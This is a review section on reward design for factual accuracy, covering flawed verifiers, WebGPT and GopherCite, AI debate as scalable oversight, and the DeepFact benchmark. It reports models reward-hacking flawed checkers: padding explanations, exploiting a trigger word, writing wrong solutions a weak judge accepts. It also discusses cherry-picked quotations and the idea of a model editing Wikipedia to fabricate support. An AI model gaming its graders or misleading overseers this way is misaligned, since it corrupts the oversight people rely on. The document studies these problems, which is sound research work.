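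*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) deals with gaps in the model's sources when AI customer support agents learn from replies written by human operators. Suppose an operator phones the warehouse and tells a customer that a parcel left at noon. An agent with no access to the warehouse can't know this, so rewarding it for matching the operator's reply would teach it to invent a time. When measuring how much of the operator's reply the agent covers, the reward therefore counts only claims that sources available to the agent can verify. It then checks the agent's own claims against the evidence the agent retrieved.

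### A task with a computable true reward

The researchers in all these experiments could only estimate how far the reward departed from the truth, because nobody knew whether some of the claims were true. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*).

The task concerns access rules, such as those that determine whether an AI agent may use a tool. A short list of rules determines whether a request is allowed or blocked, based on ten features that include the user's role and the destination of the data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all. The model receives one request and must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it.

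A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a rule blocks any request that sends a password to an outside address, and no other rule applies. The password and the address together are a minimal reason, and the user's role is irrelevant. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason) with recall (how much of one minimal reason the model cited), minus small penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

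Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this checker and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each, while the exact version scored every answer in the background. One flawed version checks only how far the cited features suffice. It can't detect padding, because adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Late in training, the model cited eight features in one explanation when three were enough to determine the decision. If those three form the only minimal reason, the true reward is about 0.55 before any penalties, but the sufficiency checker gives full marks.

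The model started with a true score of 0.731. The table shows its true score after 150 training steps, on rules it had not seen in training. Two figures are from two runs.

| Checker used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| One rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model that identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
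| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the reward from the checker reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, as had the model trained on recall alone. The checker that looked only at the decision failed for a different reason: nearly every answer had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

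The checker with a missing rule is the closest match to a grader with incomplete sources. Deleting a rule changed the decision on 2% to 10% of requests, depending on the rule, yet training still worked as well as with the exact checker. The flawed checker scored the model far too low, but it usually still ranked the better of two explanations higher, and GRPO uses little more than the ranking. A gap in a grader's sources may likewise do little harm if it lowers every answer's score by about the same amount, but it does harm when it changes which answer ranks first, as happens when one answer covers only famous people and another covers obscure ones.

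Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker *optimistic* if it tends to score answers above their true value and *pessimistic* if it tends to score them below. They relate the loss of quality to how often the checker scores the worse of two answers higher and to the share of training steps in which the answers in a group get different rewards. A developer can estimate both quantities before a full training run. When the product of the two was the same, optimistic checkers reduced quality 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones. The researchers advise developers who have to choose to err on the pessimistic side.

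That favors penalizing unsettled claims over deferring on them, though the comparison is imprecise. Most of the damage from pessimistic checkers in this experiment came from random errors, which a model can't learn to avoid. A grader that penalizes unsettled claims makes systematic errors, so a model can learn to avoid the subjects where they occur.

The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, training on sufficiency left the model 0.218 below one trained on the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison in ten runs with different software, two base models and various technical settings. They found damage in every run, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of parameters trained, accounted for the difference. As predicted, a model that was better at the task to begin with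 was damaged more, possibly because a weak model can't exploit a flaw effectively.

An ordinary score can also miss this kind of damage. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access policies, the model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly every feature. It had the highest combined score in the test because that score heavily rewarded leaving nothing out.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

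*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how a checker's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances affect training. Most of the studies concern mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the findings may not fully apply to factual writing.

If errors are random, a simple formula predicts how much they slow learning. Suppose a checker accepts a share *x* of wrong answers and rejects a share *y* of right ones. On average, a wrong answer earns *x* and a right one earns 1 − *y*, so the gap between them is

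*J* = 1 − *x* − *y*

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. When *J* is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, so the model learns nothing. When *J* is below 0, training makes the model worse.

The formula also applies to graders with incomplete sources. If the sources settle 40% of claims and are never wrong, a penalizing grader rejects 60% of true claims and accepts no false ones, while a deferring grader accepts 60% of false claims and rejects no true ones. *J* is 0.4 for both, so by this measure a model learns to prefer truth over falsehood equally fast under either rule.

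The two rules treat omitted details differently. The formula doesn't capture this difference because it compares only right and wrong answers, while a model writing a biography can also skip a detail. Because the model had that option, one rule in the earlier calculation encouraged it to leave details out, and the other encouraged it to make them up.

Experiments also suggest that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. In a study of code generation, two sets of runs had the same *J* of 0.3, but the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. It scored 20.8 when the checker made no errors. However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whose work Arunkumar and colleagues cite, found wrong rejections more harmful on grade-school math problems.

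Whether a model can learn to trigger a checker's error seems to matter more than how often the error occurs. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model solved only 0.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another study, a judge gave too much credit to phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up being the words "Thought Process:".

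A model can train against a checker that accepts some wrong answers without learning to exploit it. One team trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs pass. These false passes inflated the reward, but performance on better tests did not suffer, and the false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently never found a reliable way to produce them.

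Language models can easily produce details that no source can refute, so they can exploit a reward that increases with each one. The binary reward doesn't penalize such details, but it doesn't increase with them either, which may be why the models in that experiment wrote fewer claims.

Wrong rejections do milder damage than wrong acceptances, but the damage accumulates. In one audit of 226,000 math answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of those used unexpected formatting or notation. Models also adapt to wrong rejections. One learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

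A system called TinyV recovers some of the loss by having a small language model review only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added about 6% to the training time. The same arrangement would suit a grader that penalizes unsettled claims, since all its mistakes are among the claims it marks down.

Referral is less effective against an error that the model has learned to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried periodically replacing the flawed checker with a trusted one. Using the trusted checker every tenth step was enough when the flaw only held back progress, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. The earlier estimate that referring one unsettled claim in six removes the average gain from known falsehoods may therefore be too low in practice.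 But referring a random sample of claims in every step might work better, because trusted grades would then counteract the reward for the trigger in each step.

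## Letting the model supply the evidence

In most of the training experiments above, the developers' software chose the documents that the checker read. A model can also find sources itself and show the grader quotes that support its answer. This saves the grader a search and may settle claims that the grader's own sources leave open, but it also lets the model decide what the grader sees.

### WebGPT

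In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the open page. A program saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name, and the model wrote its answer from the saved passages. Most questions came from the same Reddit forum for simple explanations that ALCE uses.

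People first used the browser themselves, which gave the model about 6,000 examples to imitate. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. They saw each answer with its quoted passages, so they could judge its accuracy without doing their own research. From these comparisons, Nakano and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a second network that scores an answer by how likely raters are to prefer it. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one.

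Raters preferred this version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Other raters, who saw the answers without their references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite followed with a stricter rule for quotations (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The 280-billion-parameter model wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation in a fixed format. The software restricted the quotation to text that appeared word for word in the document, so the model could not invent one.

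Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation. They marked whether each answer was *plausible* (a reasonable reply to the question) and *supported* (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true), then chose the one they preferred. They were also told to reject an answer they knew to be false, so truth counted here, unlike in the attribution tests described earlier. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 rated pairs and, like the raters, was given the quotation but not the rest of the document.

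The model's best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. On the factual questions, the model's first answer met this standard only 50% of the time, and choosing the best of 64 attempts raised the rate to 80%.

GopherCite also used the reward model's score to determine when to say "I don't know". When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

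| Per 100 questions | Good answers | Poor answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, answering everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Factual, declining the least certain | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Explanations, answering everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Explanations, declining the least certain | 56 | 14 | 30 |

By declining to answer some factual questions, GopherCite lost 17 good answers and avoided 13 poor ones. On explanations, it lost 11 good answers and avoided 19 poor ones. If a poor answer does as much harm as a good one provides benefit, declining was worthwhile only for the explanations.

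### Selective quotation

Both teams warned that a model can mislead a grader with genuine quotations. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their training encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. Menick and colleagues gave the example of a study that seems convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other teams failed to replicate it.

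A model that searches widely can find some support for many false claims. Suppose one web page in 20 appears to support a particular false claim. A model that reads 50 independently chosen pages has a 92% chance of finding at least one supporting page to quote. The earlier calculation of incentives assumed that sources never support false claims, which becomes a less safe assumption the more a model searches for its own sources.

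Some of the sources were also unreliable. WebGPT's answer to a question about dreams and wishes was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of trusted websites would solve the problem, because even Wikipedia has errors and no list would cover every claim. Nakano and colleagues foresaw that a more capable model might edit Wikipedia to create the reference it needed. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it could not do this.

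An answer can be supported by its quoted source and still be false, as GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative, about the same as the 21% for the model it was built from. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

### The case for an opponent

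Both teams suggested adding a second model that looks for evidence against the first one's answer. Suppose a grader has to decide whether Captain Oru sabotaged a ship in a story that the grader hasn't read. A model arguing that Oru is innocent quotes a line in which Oru denies going near the engine. The quotation is exact, but six pages later Oru hides the engine's missing fuse. The model has no reason to mention the fuse, and the grader doesn't know to ask about it. An opponent rewarded for winning the argument has a reason to quote the passage about the fuse, which is enough to rebut the first model.

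*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models in a zero-sum game where two models argue for different answers and a grader picks the winner. In the paper's first experiment, the models took turns revealing single pixels of an image to a judge that could not see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate is meant to teach models to avoid presenting misleading evidence because an opponent will expose it, but this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

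The economists Milgrom and Roberts studied the same question in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which considers decisions that depend on evidence from several such parties. They found that competition among the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and understands what each party wants. Such a person can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out, as the car buyers did. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

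### Stories that only the debaters can read

Testing debate requires graders who cannot check the answer themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens, each with a hard question and two possible answers. Debaters could read the story, but graders saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as exact. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team.

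For comparison, some graders questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Researchers call this *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position. However, chatbots don't usually argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and tested both people and language models as graders. They used a program to mark each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and told graders to trust only verified quotations. The table combines the results of the two studies.

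| Who debated and who graded | Debate | Single adviser | Grader alone | Grader with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People debated, people graded (2023) | 84% | 74% | About 50% | About 93% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 debated, people graded (2023) | 78% | 80% | About 50% | About 93% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debated, people graded (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debated, a model graded (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

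The errors in the first row support the argument for adding an opponent. Human advisers led graders to the wrong answer 25 times, and in 13 of those cases the grader had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debates led to 24 wrong answers. In 11 of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, a mistake that better debaters could presumably avoid.

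Debate had no advantage in the second row because GPT-4 was bad at both presenting evidence and arguing convincingly for wrong answers. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself. Graders chose correctly 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human adviser did. A single adviser can therefore look safe until models become more persuasive.

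Khan and colleagues tested this by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as single advisers did. This suggests that relying on one adviser in training is risky, because a reward for convincing the grader would encourage the same persuasiveness that lowered accuracy.

Much of the judges' accuracy came from the quotations. Judges were less accurate when debaters could not quote the source, and most accurate when quoting was all that debaters could do. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A grader who can't read the source may therefore do better to ask each side for passages and keep the commentary short.

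In both studies, the hidden text settled the question. The stories are fiction, so whatever the text establishes is true, and the researchers chose questions that every earlier reader with enough time had answered correctly. The results show that debate can pass on much of a source's content to a grader who can't read it, but not that debate can settle a claim that no source covers.

### Where the advantage disappeared

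Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine tasks with language models as judges. In three tasks, as in the story experiments, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Debate beat a single adviser on every task. Compared with a judge working alone, it clearly helped only when the article was hidden from the judge, and even then it did not help the weakest judge. On the other tasks, it gave a small advantage or none. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself, so giving the grader the source is better than debate when that is possible.

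Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time makes a single adviser look worse than it would be in practice. When Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its side, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles. Judges were then more accurate with a single adviser than with a debate, because accepting whatever the adviser said was usually right.

That is less encouraging for training, because judges were about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an adviser's answers, whether right or wrong. If 88% of the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time. Now suppose that adding an opponent lowers the judge's acceptance rate to 80% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. The verdicts are then correct only 78% of the time, but the gap between the two acceptance rates,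 *J* in the earlier formula, rises from 0 to 0.4, so only the second arrangement rewards the model more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Graders in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with participants who already held mainstream or skeptical views. Both groups reached more accurate verdicts with a debate than with a single adviser, but debate helped the mainstream group more. Among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

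In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden text. About half the participants began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made little difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This supports including an opponent, but 57.6% is not far above guessing and well below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations from a story. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much of that gap is due to the quotations.

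Language models were less consistent judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model acted as judge, deciding whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarized the objections without testing them.

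When the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is useful for training, where accepting wrong solutions seems to do more damage than rejecting right ones. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so a grader may not need a full debate.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did this with the hidden stories. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems with known answers but kept those answers out of the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker judge accepted, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%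 with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. An opponent rewarded for winning will also exploit the grader's weaknesses, and a grader that is persuaded by it will reject correct answers.

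### Claims with no quotation

Some true claims have no supporting passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it directly would take a list of every president's occupations, but an opponent could refute it with one counterexample. They suggest accepting such a claim if the opponent finds no counterexample. This works well for the presidents example because presidents' careers are well documented. It would also work for a claim that something never happens in a story, because the opponent has the whole text.

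Letting the model supply the evidence works badly for the claim that Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03. The model has no source for the time, and the opponent has no source that contradicts it. The grader still has to choose between deferring to the model and penalizing it, which means deciding which side has the burden of proof. The graders in the story experiments never faced this problem, because one of the two answers was always correct.

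The more often the opponent can refute false claims, the more its failure to refute a claim supports that claim. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the opponent never finds evidence against a true one. If the opponent can refute 90% of false claims, a claim it fails to refute is 91% likely to be true. If it can refute only 10%, the claim is 53% likely to be true, so the grader has learned almost nothing. The opponent's success rate plays the same role as the grader's coverage of false claims in the earlier calculation.

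An opponent can still be useful when it has nothing to quote. Menick and colleagues point out that if no web page says Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a truthful answer has no quotation to rely on. But an opponent could tell the grader that an advertising slogan is not evidence about what a drink does. Other claims need a different kind of evidence. To check another example from Menick and colleagues, that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", a grader would need a program to count the articles that do.

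### Debaters who share an error

If both models believe the same falsehood and are free to choose their sides, they will agree, and the grader will hear no objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that a judge will almost always accept an answer on which two advisers agree. Suppose two models are each wrong on 12% of two-choice questions. They will agree on a wrong answer about 1.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 12% of the time if they always make the same errors. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to 12%.

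Requiring the opponent to argue the other side prevents this agreement. In one of the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model defended the answer it had chosen, and a second copy of the model had to argue against it. When the chosen answer was wrong, both debaters were copies of the model that had made the mistake, but judges still caught far more of these wrong answers than they did with a single adviser. Apparently, a model can find good arguments for an answer it would not have chosen when it has to defend it.

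Assigning sides doesn't help if the error is in the sources. Suppose every page the debaters can find gives the wrong birth year for a painter. The side defending the right year has nothing to quote, while the other side has several exact quotations, so a grader who trusts verified quotations will choose the wrong year. One debater wants the truth known, as the economists' condition requires, but can't prove it. An opponent with a different search engine or access to other archives might find a page with the right year, but a second copy of the model with the same pages would not.

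## Letting the model dispute the reference

If a reference is wrong, a model that has found better evidence loses points for a correct answer. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lets the model submit evidence against a label in the answer key, and an auditor decides whether to change the label before the model gets its score. This is a form of referral in which the grader passes on disagreements as well as claims it can't settle.

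### Why research reports strain an answer key

DeepFact tests automated fact-checkers on "deep research" reports, which AI systems write after searching and reading many documents. A checker receives one sentence along with the whole report, and must label the sentence as supported by the published literature, contradicted by it or inconclusive. A sentence counts as supported only if the literature supports every part of it.

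Keys for short factual questions tend to leave out correct answers, and a reliable key for a research report is even harder to write. A report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences, and a difficult one can take hours to check. Many sentences combine findings from several papers, and many have no citation. A cited paper may also be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so it can support a sentence that the wider literature contradicts. To separate citation support from truth, *CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, has its judge give two verdicts on each claim, one based only on the original citation and one on all the evidence.

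Adding annotators helps less than expected. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that specialists in one branch of language model research were slower and less accurate when they checked a report on another branch. Second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Testing the experts

For the main study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students with first-author publications in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each wrote six research questions in their specialty. Three AI systems wrote reports answering the questions, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set had 15 reports, so there were only about five experts.

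The experts labeled about 40 sentences per report, mostly sentences that were important or that an automated checker had flagged as doubtful. Of the 621 sentences, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. For example, they swapped the names credited with two findings or changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor". The other 23 were narrow claims that a language model and then a person had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that the work contained hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them. When they later saw the intended answers, they agreed with 99.3%.

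Working alone, the experts got 87 of the 143 hidden tests right, or 60.8%. Someone who marked every sentence "unsupported" would have scored 84%, because the researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, a ratio the experts did not know. At most 23 of the experts' 56 mistakes can have been on supported claims, so they must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 inserted errors.

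The figure mainly measures how well experts catch errors, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences could be quite different. Among the test sentences that the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported. If the experts got all 23 supported claims right, they caught 53% of the inserted errors. At those rates, they would get about 87% of ordinary sentences right but still miss nearly half of the errors, which is a serious weakness in an answer key for fact-checkers.

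### One claim through audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues call their procedure *audit-then-score*. One of the altered sentences says that about one in 300 bacterial cells in typical human-affected soil carries an antibiotic resistance gene. The original sentence gave about one in 1,000. Suppose an expert misses the change:

1. The expert labels the sentence "supported" and adds a brief justification.
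2. A fact-checking model, called the *challenger*, searches the literature and concludes that the sentence is contradicted. Since this conflicts with the key, it submits its verdict and a rationale citing the lower figure.
3. An auditor compares this rationale with the one on file, and accepts the challenge only if the new one has better evidence or reasoning.
4. If the auditor accepts, the new label and rationale go into the next version of the benchmark.
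5. The challenger is scored against that version and gets credit for this sentence.

A fixed benchmark would have marked the challenger wrong at step 2, but audit-then-score does so only if the auditor rejects the challenger's evidence.

### From 61% to 91%

After the first labeling, the experts served as auditors for three more rounds, each with a different challenger. The first was SmolAgents, an open-source agent system running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval, a checker that Huang and colleagues built, also running GPT-4.1, and the third was the same checker running GPT-5. The experts were told only that both their own labels and the challenger's could be wrong.

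Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to about 86%, and finally to 90.9%. Only the last two figures beat the 84% that marking everything "unsupported" would score.

The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct what happened to the 143 hidden tests in the first audit round:

| Expert's first label | Challenger's verdict | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
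|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 32 of 40 correct challenges and only 4 of 23 wrong ones. They ended the round well ahead of the challenger, which was right on 73% of the hidden tests. This is good evidence that they weighed the challenges rather than simply deferring to the machine.

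It is weaker evidence that the challenges caused the whole rise, because no group of experts rechecked its labels without seeing a challenger's evidence. Some of the rise could have come from rechecking alone.

Audits required less effort than the first labeling. The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the first round accounted for about two thirds of the effort on the test set. The number of sentences that needed an expert fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round still brought accuracy to 89.5%, and auditing half brought it to 85.3%.

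### Automated auditors and the margin over SAFE

Huang and colleagues also had the three challengers audit each other. In every pairing, auditing made the challenger's labels more accurate. It made little difference whether a weaker system audited a stronger one or the reverse, so the available evidence seems to have limited the results more than the auditor's skill did. An auditor can pick the better of two rationales, but a benchmark needs better searchers to find new evidence.

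On the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1, while SAFE, the search-based grader described earlier, was 55.9% accurate with the same model. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, summarizes full documents, and asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries leave out. SAFE relies on search snippets and correctly marked only 40.6% of the supported sentences as supported, compared with 88.2% for DeepFact-Eval. SAFE was less accurate overall than a checker that accepted every sentence, which would have scored about 59% by the figures above.

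The comparison favors DeepFact-Eval in two ways. SAFE splits a sentence into smaller claims, and Huang and colleagues failed the whole sentence if SAFE found even one claim unsupported. DeepFact-Eval was also the challenger in the last two rounds, so some labels are in the answer key because of its arguments, while SAFE had no chance to dispute any. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden tests, so the researchers scored all the systems on the existing labels without another audit.

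These advantages probably don't explain the whole gap, given how many supported sentences SAFE rejected. But DeepFact-Eval is expensive, at about $1.16 per sentence. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Convincing but wrong rationales

An auditor has to be open to persuasion, or there is no point in hearing challenges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in courts, where a judge should be willing to change their mind but should not always side with the most convincing advocate.

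One of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes shows how a wrong rationale can look sound. A research report said that researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval marked this as supported because the cited paper says so and names an earlier work as an example. An expert looked up the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges instead of training a reward model. Because DeepFact-Eval's rationale accurately reported what the cited paper says, an auditor could not reject it just by comparing it with the expert's rationale and had to open the earlier work too.

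Automated auditors may be easier to mislead. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was an ordinary, plausible one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones.

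The judges also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so the explanations mostly made them more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. An auditor in DeepFact has some protection that these judges lacked, because it also sees the rationale for the existing label.

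### Errors that nobody disputes

An audit can't correct an error that the key and the challenger share, because no dispute arises. In the first audit round, such shared errors account for 16 of the 28 hidden tests that the experts still had wrong at the end.

Auditing only the disputes also inflates the challenger's score. Suppose a challenger agrees with the key on 80 of 100 claims, but both are wrong on 8 of those, and the challenger is right on 9 of the 20 claims it disputes. Its true accuracy is 81% (72 + 9). A perfect auditor would accept the 9 correct challenges and reject the other 11, but the challenger would score 89% (80 + 9) because the 8 shared errors still count as correct. An audit of its own challenges can raise its score but never lower it.

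Medical researchers call this problem *discrepant resolution*. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one, then retest only the samples on which the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration singled out the practice and its problems in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

Huang and colleagues did something similar when they tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. It disagreed with the label on 29 of 188 claims. After the researchers and experts reviewed those 29, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, but nobody reviewed the 159 claims where it agreed with the label. The higher figure also appears to count DeepFact-Eval as correct on 12 claims whose listed evidence did not justify the label, although a badly supported label can still be right.

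The hidden tests are a partial remedy, because their answers are known whether or not anyone disputes them. After the last round, 13 of the 143 still had the wrong label. Another remedy is to audit a random sample of the undisputed labels, which *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests as an extension of its own method. In that project, models only flagged doubtful labels. People then reviewed the 363 flagged items independently and corrected 211 of them.

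Shared errors are a bigger concern when the auditor is also a model. The experts' and the first challenger's errors were fairly independent. Both were wrong on 16 hidden tests, and chance would predict about 15. Models' errors overlap much more with each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

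Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the three judges were worth about 1.4. Choosing an auditor from a different company may therefore not help much. All three systems in DeepFact's automated audits ran on OpenAI models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer have especially similar errors.

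### Drift toward the strongest challenger

Huang and colleagues plan to use mostly automated auditors for future updates. They warn that repeated updates could tune the labels to the challenger's style of reasoning or search habits. For example, if a challenger never reads paywalled papers, its successful challenges will all rest on open papers, and later checkers that read the same papers will score better. To guard against this, they plan a new expert audit once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels, which is 32 sentences in the test set.

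To save money, they also plan to hold an audit only when a new challenger beats the current labels on the hidden tests. The labels score 90.9%, so few systems will qualify. A weaker checker that is right about a disputed sentence will be marked wrong without an audit, as it would be on a fixed benchmark.

Scores also depend on the benchmark version. If one checker scored 80% on an early version and another scored 82% on a later one, the second might be better, or the labels might have changed in its favor. Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers always name the version and compare systems either on a frozen version or by rescoring saved answers. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) makes a similar case for documenting what changed between versions.

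### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

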